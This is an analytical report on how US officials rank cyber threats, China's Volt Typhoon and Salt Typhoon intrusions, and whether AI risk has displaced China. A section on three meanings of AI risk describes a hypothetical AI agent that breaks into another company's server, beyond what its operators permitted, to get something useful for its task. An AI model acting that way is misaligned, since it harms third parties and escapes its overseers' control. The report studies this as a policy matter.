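# AI and China in US national-security threat rankings

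## How the United States ranks threats, and what it would mean for AI to displace China

The US government regularly publishes reports on threats to the country, and for several years its officials named China as the leading cyber threat. Chinese state hackers spied on American networks, and US agencies also accused them of pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime so that they can disrupt it in a crisis. In 2026 much of the attention on Chinese hacking shifted to artificial intelligence (AI). AI models had learned to find and exploit software flaws, and AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) broke into real systems without authorisation. Whether AI has displaced China in official thinking depends partly on those events and partly on what counts as a ranking, because American officials seldom list threats in numbered order.

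### Who does the ranking

The best-known ranking is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report in which the US intelligence agencies jointly describe threats to the country. Intelligence chiefs used to present it to Congress each year by custom. In 2020 the Trump administration did not appear, and Congress turned the custom into law. Emily Harding, who had helped write and review earlier assessments, recounts this in *The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

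Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 requires the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to send a report on worldwide threats to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday of February each year. The text appears in the U.S. Code after the section titled *National intelligence strategy*. The report must be unclassified, and the agencies may put material in a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. The DNI must also testify in public if the committees ask.

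The annual threat assessment is slow to produce. Harding describes months of drafting and a review by 18 agencies for some 25 pages, which give the agencies' conclusions without the evidence behind them. In 2021 a power outage at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant came too late for that year's edition. The delay matters more for AI, because its capabilities can change within a few months. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) used information available up to 14 March 2026, and the next edition is not due until 1 February 2027. For developments from April 2026 onwards, evidence of how the government ranks threats has to come from speeches, orders, budgets and hearings.

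The White House ranks threats in the National Security Strategy, the president's statement of aims and priorities. That document shapes how the intelligence agencies order threats. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), presented the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment to the Senate, she said it followed the strategy's structure of priorities (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

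The White House also controls a ranking that the public does not see. ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, a directive signed in January 2021, has the president and the national security adviser choose the top tier of intelligence priorities. Agencies use the priorities to decide what to collect and how to plan their budgets. An older version of the directive, ODNI's *ICD 204* (2007), describes the result more clearly as a matrix that assigns priorities to countries and non-state actors under each topic the president has approved. Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for running US intelligence. If anyone in government has formally ranked AI above China, they most likely did so in this matrix. The government shares a version with Britain, Canada, Australia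 and New Zealand but does not publish it, so outsiders must rely on weaker evidence.

At the Pentagon, the National Defense Strategy sets military priorities, and the Defense Intelligence Agency issues its own worldwide threat assessment. HSToday's *DIA Releases 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* identified cyber threats, cartels and a global military build-up as the main themes of that year's edition. Congress publishes no list of threats but ranks them through its spending, legislation and hearings.

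Six offices recur in any account of cyber threats:

- The DNI coordinates the intelligence agencies and presents the Annual Threat Assessment.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and protects classified government networks.
- Cyber Command, a military command, defends the Pentagon's networks and carries out cyber operations against adversaries.
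- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, telecoms, banking and hospitals.
- The FBI investigates intrusions inside the United States and hunts foreign spies there.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House.

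The people in these posts change often. In late November 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a vacuum at the top of the government's cyber team. A new official's speech may therefore reflect the change in personnel more than any shift in the government's view.

### How to read an unnumbered list

Since the documents carry no numbers, readers look at what comes first, how much room it gets and how strongly the agencies word it.

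The order of topics is the most obvious clue to how the agencies rank threats, though they used to warn against reading it that way. In the first edition under the new law, ODNI (2021) cautioned that the order "does not necessarily indicate their relative importance", and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) repeated the sentence. Both editions opened with China, and few people took the caution seriously. Delaney, in *US intelligence assessment moves China to the top of the threat list*, read the 2021 order as a ranking, and Harding wrote that China came first "for a reason".

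They were probably right, because the space given to each country had changed as well. The 2019 edition covered "China and Russia" together in about two-thirds of a page, inside a section on regional threats. Overt Defense's *US Intelligence Community Releases Annual Threat Assessment* (2021) pointed out that each country now had three pages to itself, placed before every transnational problem.

The introduction and foreword reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2025)* (2025) omit the earlier caution, and the foreword states that non-state actors come first and major states afterwards. The 2026 edition also omits it and begins with threats to the homeland. These changes show that somebody chose the order on purpose, but they don't necessarily make it a better guide than before. If the choice follows the president's strategy, a lower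 place for China on the contents page may reflect White House policy and have little to do with what Chinese hackers are doing.

The wording of threat rankings also needs careful reading, mainly because a superlative applies only to the category it describes. In March 2025, Gabbard told Congress that cartels and gangs "most immediately and directly threaten the United States" (The Washington Times, 2025). She was ranking criminals above China among all threats, which left open who led in hacking. The claim that AI has displaced China is chiefly about cyber threats, so the agencies' wording on cyber matters most. Even on cyber, official statements can differ. In March 2026, the written assessment named China alone as the most active and persistent cyber threat, while Gabbard's opening remarks named China and Russia together.

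### Intent, capability and opportunity

The wording reflects a fairly standard way of judging a threat. Analysts ask whether an actor wants to do harm (intent), has the means (capability) and can reach the target (opportunity, or access). In 2021 the agencies judged that Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang had shown "the capability and intent" to advance their interests at America's expense.

The 2026 assessment applied all three tests to terrorism. Al-Qaeda and ISIS still intended to attack the United States, but military operations had reduced their capability and stricter border controls had reduced their access. The agencies therefore thought the most likely attacker was a lone offender already living in the country, who might be inspired by those groups and would not need to cross the border.

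China rates high as a threat on capability, opportunity and intent. It has skilled hackers, and pre-positioning gives it opportunity in advance. Intent is the hardest to judge, because access that would let an intruder shut off a water system would often be useful for spying too. Investigators who find the intruder cannot tell from the access alone what the government behind it means to do, or when.

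The three tests assume an actor with aims, but only two of the three things officials call AI risk involve one.

### Three meanings of "AI risk"

In an AI-enabled attack, people working for a state or for themselves use AI to do some or most of the work. In March 2026, Gabbard gave the example of hackers who had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort data from targets that included government bodies, health care and emergency services. The hackers supplied the intent, and AI added to their capability. AI can also add to attackers' opportunity by speeding up the search for weak points. The FBI treated AI in much the same way when it released a new cyber strategy in September 2026. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that the bureau's officials presented AI as strengthening existing opponents.

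AI rivalry is a contest between states to lead in the technology, in which the adversary is a government with known ambitions. The standard example is China, which aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to the 2026 assessment. This worries Washington even if no one hacks anything, because it fears that the leader will gain economic and military advantages over everyone else.

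Unauthorised agent action is harm an AI agent causes by going beyond what its developer or user permitted. Gabbard alluded to this when she spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". For example, a company might give an agent a hard problem to solve on the company's own computers. The agent finds that another firm's server holds something useful, breaks in and takes it. Nobody at the company wanted a break-in, and no foreign intelligence service or criminal gang gained from it.

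This is the only one of the three cases with no human adversary. The company may have been careless, but it was not hostile. It gave the agent its capability by building or buying the model, and its opportunity by connecting it to a network. An analyst who required hostile human intent would have to score the case at zero, which can't be right if a hospital's systems are down. A dam failure is perhaps a better comparison than an enemy attack, although the agent, unlike a dam, searches for ways around a barrier.

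The usual responses to Chinese hacking would also be poorly suited to an AI agent. The United States can indict Chinese hackers, impose sanctions on their employers or threaten to retaliate. The measures available for an agent are better testing, tighter containment and legal liability, all of which fall on its developer. The intelligence agencies would also have trouble detecting such a case. Harding explains that agencies focused abroad generally need a foreign connection before they may act, and that they stop collecting when activity crosses into the United States, where the FBI takes over with much weaker means of gathering intelligence. She was writing about foreign spies who rent American servers to hide in that gap, but an American company's agent running on American computers would be in it from the start.

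These categories can overlap. A Chinese hacking team could lose control of its own agent midway through an AI-enabled attack, which would then become unauthorised agent action. The victim might not be able to tell the difference for days.

AI can push China down the list of threats only if officials come to care more about AI agents acting on their own, or about criminals armed with AI, than about what Beijing does. Other worries about AI involve China too. If Chinese state hackers attack with AI, an official who worries more about AI-enabled attacks has one more reason to worry about China, and China is already a party to the AI rivalry. National security experts who testified to Congress in July 2026 also linked the two subjects. IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn* (2026) summarized their message as threats led by China and accelerated by AI.

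### Four measures of displacement

The first measure to check is stated rank, which is the order, space and wording that officials give to AI and to China. It is easy to observe, but officials can also change it easily, and it reflects diplomatic aims as well as the danger itself. An administration that wants better relations with Beijing may soften its language about Chinese hacking while the hacking continues as before, which would lower China's stated rank without AI having displaced it.

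Spending is harder to fake than a stated ranking. In its published strategy, ODNI (2024) undertook to align intelligence spending with the president's strategy, the defence strategy and the Annual Threat Assessment, so a real change in rank should eventually show up in the budget. It would be hard to detect, though, because the government keeps most details of intelligence spending secret and much cyber defence protects against all attackers. For example, in September 2026 the FBI advised organisations to repair software flaws continuously instead of once a quarter. Money spent on this protects a power company from Chinese intruders, criminals using AI and stray AI agents, so it cannot be divided among those threats.

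Agency mandates, which determine which office must deal with which danger, can change much faster than budgets. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October 2026 President Trump put the DNI, by then Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal AI task force. CISA had no visible part in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A mandate shows what a president wants an agency to be responsible for, but staff and money may not follow, and the agency may keep its old duties as well.

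Congressional attention shows in hearings, bills and enacted laws. These deserve different weights because a hearing takes a morning, while a statute such as Section 617 binds even administrations that would rather not comply. A hearing on Chinese AI should count under both AI and China. Counting it only under AI would make AI appear to be displacing China when Congress was treating the two as one problem.

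By any of these measures, AI displaces China only if AI rises as a concern and China falls. If both rise, officials have only added a concern. If they treat AI mainly as China's weapon or goal, the two concerns have merged.

These measures can disagree. Clayton's appointment raised AI's rank as measured by mandates, but it moved no analysts off China and did not change the agencies' March wording on Chinese hacking. That same week, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for closer work with industry to counter China and secure critical infrastructure, in remarks that also dealt with AI regulation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Budgets could lag behind the appointment and the remarks by a year or more, since Congress would have settled much of the current year's spending before the alarm about AI began.

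## 2023 to January 2025: Chinese intrusions become the leading cyber concern

Chinese hackers had been stealing American secrets for some 20 years before 2023, but China came to head the list of cyber threats because of two newer campaigns. In Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers got into organisations that run power, water and transport, apparently to prepare for sabotage. In Salt Typhoon, they got into phone companies and collected information on senior politicians.

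### How Volt Typhoon got in and stayed

*Major Cyber Incident*, a case study by Bamber and Shelley (2026) for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, dates the start of the campaign to mid-2021. Microsoft and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) made it public on 24 May 2023. Microsoft judged, with only medium confidence, that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024 the US agencies had "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure, for reasons given in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint warning with the NSA, the FBI and seven other agencies.

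The agencies had found the hackers mainly in communications, energy, transport and water organisations, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. Some victims were small, such as the electricity and water department in Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two towns near Boston. The FBI phoned the department's assistant general manager in November 2023. Chinese hackers had been in its systems for nearly ten months, according to *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*, by the security company CybelAngel.

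In a typical intrusion, as CISA and its partners described it, the hackers first studied the target's network layout, who ran the network and how staff normally behaved. They then broke in through an internet-facing device, such as a firewall or a router, using a flaw that the owner had not patched or that nobody else had discovered. Once inside, they looked for an administrator's password. With it they could reach the domain controller, the server that manages who may log in to what, and copy its database of usernames and scrambled passwords. They probably unscrambled the passwords on their own computers, out of the victim's sight, which would let them log in as almost anyone.

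The hackers entered utilities through their office networks, which handle things like email and billing. They then tested whether they could get from there to the operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. These attempts to reach the equipment worried officials most. In one confirmed case, the hackers reached a control system and were in a position to move to another.

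The hackers used very little malicious software. They mostly typed commands into the administration tools that come with Windows, a technique that security specialists call living off the land. This left hardly any foreign code for antivirus programs to detect. The hackers also deleted selected log entries, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours. The agencies found signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

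Politicians were slow to understand this. *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024), the transcript of a January 2024 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), shows members repeatedly speaking of Chinese malware. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, told them that "this is actually not a malware issue". A company can delete malware, but an intruder with working passwords looks like a member of staff, and to remove one the company has to change every password the intruder might have copied.

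The hackers hid the origin of their traffic by passing it through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. The routers' owners were not the targets and had little reason to notice.

### Why officials thought the aim was sabotage

A town water department holds few secrets that a foreign government would want, although some of the small victims provided services to larger organisations or important locations. The hackers also behaved unusually for spies. Once they had working passwords, they did very little except return occasionally to copy the password database again. In one case they probably took it from three domain controllers over four years. This looked to the agencies like an effort to keep their stolen passwords current.

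Officials connected the campaign to Taiwan partly because of where the victims were. American forces defending Taiwan would depend on bases and communications in the Pacific. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the NSA and Cyber Command, told the House committee that an attack on infrastructure in Guam could have a "very significant impact" on the options of the US commander in the region. Easterly also pointed to Chinese military doctrine, which she said aims to cause panic in an enemy's society. She said Beijing believed failing pipelines, phones and water systems would break Americans' will to defend Taiwan.

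This is a reasonable inference, but some politicians overstated it. Mike Gallagher, the committee's chairman, said the "sole purpose" of the intrusions was to be ready to destroy infrastructure. Later evidence is more mixed. Investigators at Littleton found that the hackers had taken operational data. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) quotes Mike Horka, who tracks the group for the telecoms company Lumen, as saying the group also stole documents about military operations. Horka thinks the aim is "a combination of the two", meaning espionage and pre-positioning.

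That does not disprove the officials' case. Horka's team agrees with them about pre-positioning, in part because so many victims are in Hawaii, California and Texas, which hold bases and communications that support US operations in the Pacific. But the same access can serve both espionage and sabotage, so neither the presence nor the absence of data theft shows whether the hackers planned sabotage. In 2024, the agencies had relied on its absence as evidence that they did. When the committee met, nobody had seen the hackers disrupt anything.

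### The January 2024 testimony

Nakasone and Easterly testified at the House hearing on 31 January 2024, alongside Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, and Harry Coker, the National Cyber Director. Wray said the FBI, with a court's permission, had just shut the Chinese hackers out of hundreds of hijacked routers. Easterly said CISA teams had found and removed Chinese intruders in aviation, water, energy and transport, and that these were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". Nakasone called defending against the pre-positioning "our top priority".

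Wray called China "the defining threat of your generation". In the transcript, he was talking about China's whole assault on American security and the economy, including human spies and disguised investments, though later accounts often apply the phrase to Volt Typhoon or to Chinese hackers. He was ranking China among all threats, which is a stronger claim than ranking it first in hacking.

Wray said at the hearing that if every FBI cyber agent and intelligence analyst worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to one. He had made the same comparison at an earlier hearing, where he asked for 192 more cyber posts in the fiscal 2024 budget, as The Record reported in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*.

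Wray's ratio compares all of China's hackers with only the FBI's cyber staff, leaving out the NSA and Cyber Command. Nakasone replied at the same hearing that once private companies are counted, "we outnumber them". The ratio is better evidence of what Wray wanted Congress to fund than of the two countries' relative cyber strength.

Asked how much of the FBI's effort went to China, Wray said it was the biggest part of the counterintelligence programme "by far", and probably of the cyber programme too. By its director's rough account, the bureau's spending seems to have matched its language about China. The policy documents were less focused on China. Coker described the National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 as "threat-agnostic", meaning it was built to work against any attacker.

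The intelligence agencies' annual assessment for 2024 also named China as the most active and persistent cyber threat. By then most officials had reached the same conclusion because of Volt Typhoon, and the public did not yet know about Salt Typhoon.

### Salt Typhoon

In early October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had breached AT&T and Verizon, and might also have reached the systems the government uses for court-authorised wiretaps (Carrier Management, 2024). China denied involvement. On 4 December the White House said the hackers had compromised eight American telecoms firms and were still inside some of them (Bloomberg Law, *Chinese Hackers Breached Eight US Telecoms, White House Says*, 2024). By the end of the month the count had risen to nine. The ninth breach was discovered only after the government had told telecoms firms what signs to look for (The Record,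 *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*).

That suggests the count depended on who had looked, so nine is best read as a minimum. Lumen was among the victims. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream, and puts the campaign's total at hundreds of companies.

The hackers took call records, which show who a person called, when, for how long and from where. They sometimes intercepted calls and text messages too. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance, Senator Chuck Schumer and staff of Kamala Harris, then the vice president, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Federal agencies said the hackers' access also let them locate millions of people, Tech Monitor reported.

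Salt Typhoon's motive, unlike that of the earlier intrusions, did not have to be inferred. It was espionage of a kind governments have always attempted, on a very large scale. By the usual standards it was less menacing than hidden access to a water plant's systems, but it probably did as much to raise China's rank because its victims included lawmakers and presidential candidates.

The government already knew about the weakness. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report that CISA commissioned and received in June 2022, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. This is hard to establish, because the report covered flaws in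 SS7, an old signalling system, and former officials say the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance but did not get in through it. Standards might still have helped, since Biden administration officials blamed the breaches on missing basics such as up-to-date patches and stronger logins for administrators. Officials raised the alarm when they found the intruders, more than two years after learning of the weakness.

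### Where AI stood

AI barely figured in any of this. None of the four witnesses mentioned it in their opening remarks to the House committee. Under questioning, Wray said AI would strengthen foreign propaganda and that China might use Americans' personal data from TikTok in influence operations. He also mentioned deepfakes, which are faked recordings and images of real people. Easterly hoped AI could help rewrite the insecure code that hackers exploit.

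Other parts of the government mostly treated AI as a technology to keep from China. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, largely because of their military uses. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

When the NSA set up an AI Security Center, it too was chiefly worried about what China and others might do to American models, rather than about AI itself. Nakasone announced the centre in September 2023, after an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. The centre was to help American companies and defence agencies protect their AI systems from foreign attackers. Its first major guidance, in April 2024, dealt with how to deploy AI systems securely.

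In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation and fixing code. OpenAI concluded that the models added little to what attackers could already do with other tools.

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, mostly concerned how to keep the American lead in AI and use the technology in defence and intelligence. It also made foreign competitors' spying on the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority. This in effect moved AI up the threat rankings, as a technology that other countries might steal.

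But the memorandum also treated the models themselves as a possible source of danger. It told the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable at the time) before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious actions on its own. The NSA's centre was to develop classified tests of how far AI could speed up cyberattacks. So before Biden left office in January 2025, the government had identified both AI-enabled attacks and unauthorised actions by AI agents as risks to test for, while Chinese hackers were already inside phone networks.

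### Whether the hackers were removed

Officials have struggled to say whether Salt Typhoon has ended, or when. T-Mobile's removal of the hackers was perhaps the cleanest. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, in 2024 and cut its cable. Other companies took longer. In December 2024 the FBI and CISA had no timeline for full removal, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). By early January 2025 AT&T said it detected "no activity by nation-state actors" in its networks "at this time", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

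Hackers who are lying low produce no activity to detect, so a company that detects none may still have them in its network. Later in 2025 Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant" in the networks, which implies that they were still there (CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*). The office of Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the companies had failed to prove the hackers were gone (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*). In February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, called the threat from the group "still very much ongoing" (CyberScoop's *FBI*, 2026).

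Even removing the hackers completely would not recover the data they took. Machtinger expected China to hold it "in perpetuity" for later use, but admitted that the FBI did not know exactly what Beijing planned to do with it (Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026)).

The record on Volt Typhoon is worse. The FBI's router operation in January 2024 removed one of the group's hiding places, but the hackers had been building another since late 2023. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Horka's team at Lumen found the hackers linking several hijacked devices into a chain, using it to reach a target, and taking it apart after a session averaging about four hours. They can build a new chain in less than two minutes. Over three years Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms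 firms, defence contractors, government bodies and operators of water, energy and rail systems. Horka warned that this count was incomplete.

Federal authorities continued their efforts in August 2026, when they disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked devices for years against targets including the Department of Energy and power companies, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). Such operations cut the routes that hackers use but do not cancel passwords already stolen. Authorities also have little to seize on the newer routes because, as Horka told Kapko, "there isn't one network to take down".

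## 2025: policy towards China softens and the first AI-run intrusions are reported

Telecoms companies were still searching their networks for Salt Typhoon's hackers when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Over the next 11 months his administration dropped or weakened several responses to Chinese hacking and agreed to let China buy better AI chips. That year Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that a criminal and then a Chinese state group had used Claude to break into computers.

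The softer line on Chinese hacking had causes other than AI, although both it and the first reported AI-run intrusions came before the alarm about AI in 2026.

### The review board and the telecoms rules

On 20 January, the day Trump took office, acting secretary of homeland security Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and private experts to investigate major hacks. Late in 2024 it had started to study the breach of nine American telecoms firms, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

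Huffman wrote in a memo that the department was committed to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. He told the departing members they could reapply. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) predicted a delay to the Salt Typhoon inquiry. A former adviser to the department, writing in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), called the dismissals dangerous and purely political, and expected the new committees to tell Trump what he wanted to hear.

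The order covered every committee, so it is weak evidence of how the administration ranked China. Huffman may not have been thinking about Salt Typhoon, one of the largest Chinese hacks, but his order left nobody to run the inquiry into it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, dropped measures that were more directly about Salt Typhoon. On 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office, it had ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. The ruling and the rules proposed with it would have made companies certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks, according to The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025). On 20 November the commission, which by then had a Republican majority, voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposals.

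The legal dispute concerned a 1994 wiretapping law that requires phone companies to ensure that wiretaps on their premises start only with lawful authority. The Biden-era commission had inferred from this a duty to secure the whole network. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against the reversal, defended that reading in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025). The majority replied in the FCC's order, *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), that the law covers only the part of the network that handles wiretaps.

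The majority also thought the ruling was unnecessary. After months of talks, the companies had agreed to patch old equipment faster, review who could log in to what, hunt for intruders and share more information. Gomez called such arrangements "handshake agreements without teeth". She had proposed a bipartisan effort to write better rules, but the majority declined. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), from three industry groups that had petitioned against the ruling in February, welcomed the vote and argued that companies needed agility to respond to complex threats.

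Gomez seems to have the stronger practical argument. The commission itself says the hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The companies were free to fix these before the hack but didn't, which is a reason to doubt that promises will be enough.

The commission's majority was lenient with the American firms that Chinese hackers had breached, but it was strict with Chinese firms. In the same order, it blamed Chinese state hackers for Salt Typhoon and listed its own actions against Chinese companies. For example, it had moved to stop recognising equipment-testing labs under Chinese control and had begun to revoke the operating rights of HKT, a Hong Kong telecoms firm.

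### The Busan truce and the shelved sanctions

Trade played no obvious part in either of those decisions, but it was central to the truce that followed. On 9 October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed the truce on 30 October.

China suspended the new controls and promised to buy American soybeans and restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. It also suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of companies already on its lists. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*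 counted that suspension as a national security concession. The published terms do not cover hacking.

The truce seems to have affected hacking policy anyway. On 3 December the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, over Salt Typhoon. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) attributed the halt to a wish to avoid derailing the truce. The Financial Times relied on unnamed officials and others familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify its account.

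The Treasury declined to comment for Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). An unnamed US official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". In the remarks Axios quoted, the official defended the policy and did not deny the pause. The official also pointed out that the United States still barred sales of its best AI chips, and that the truce had secured rare earths and Chinese action on fentanyl.

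Critics replied that the pause conceded too much. CNAS's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* (2025) argued that it sent the wrong message to Beijing and to the Asian allies that Chinese hackers also target. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios, "We've made ourselves into a big target." But he also said that earlier administrations had often softened their line on China during economic talks, and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were still available. On that view, the pause would be fairly ordinary unless it lasted a long time, which would mean that Beijing had secured immunity from sanctions.

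Axios concluded that striking back at Chinese hackers had become a lower priority than managing trade with Beijing. If the report of the pause is right, Chinese hacking did drop in rank, but it dropped below trade rather than below AI.

### Selling AI chips to China

The administration had already reversed its policy on AI chips. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. It lifted the ban three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

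On 8 December, five days after the report about sanctions, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. Trump promised to limit sales to approved customers under conditions that allowed for "continued strong national security" (The National, 2025).

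The reported reason was competition from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Trump had concluded that the security risk was low because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it enough to overwhelm Huawei.

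Chris McGuire, a China specialist, disputed this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. He wrote that the H200 was better than any chip Huawei planned to make for at least two years, and that Huawei could produce only limited numbers of its own weaker chips. Both sides may be right about performance, since a company can match a system of strong chips by linking more weak ones. But if Huawei needs more chips per system and can't make many, it can't build many systems, and Nvidia's chips would relieve a shortage.

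McGuire estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the AI computing power that China could add in 2026. Stewart Baker, a former NSA and Homeland Security official, rejected the argument that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. He called it "a delusion" in Michael West Media's *Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security concerns*, saying China would keep building its own chip industry whatever it bought.

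Far fewer chips arrived than McGuire feared. The Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first limited deliveries to the mainland came in August.

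In November 2026 Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200 family in one quarter, but was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Washington had issued new export rules the day before.

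For most of that year, Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. It restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and AsiaOne reported that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without its approval. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler was pressing his staff to approve sales faster. The number delivered is therefore a poor measure of American priorities, because Washington was willing to sell far more than China would accept.

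This also counts against the idea that fear of AI was pushing other concerns aside in 2025. An administration growing more worried about the AI race would presumably have kept its chip controls, which McGuire thought were the only American policy that could slow China down.

### What officials still said about China

The administration's statements about Chinese hacking changed less than its actions. In September 2025 the NSA and partner agencies warned that Chinese state hackers were compromising networks worldwide to feed a global espionage system. The FCC cited the warning two months later in the order that rescinded the telecoms ruling. Later in the year the FBI's top cyber official still described Salt Typhoon as lying dormant in American networks.

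The National Security Strategy of December 2025 took a softer line on China overall. CISA, which issues many of the warnings about Chinese hackers, lost more than a third of its staff that year.

Officials, in public and through leaks, attributed the softer policy to wasteful committees, the limits of a wiretapping law, the trade truce and Huawei's progress. They did not cite a growing danger from AI. Action against Chinese hacking had therefore weakened well before AI became the main worry, mostly for commercial and deregulatory reasons. Comparisons of official attention in late 2026 with the peak of concern in 2024 should allow for this earlier decline, which AI did not cause.

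### The extortion case of August 2025

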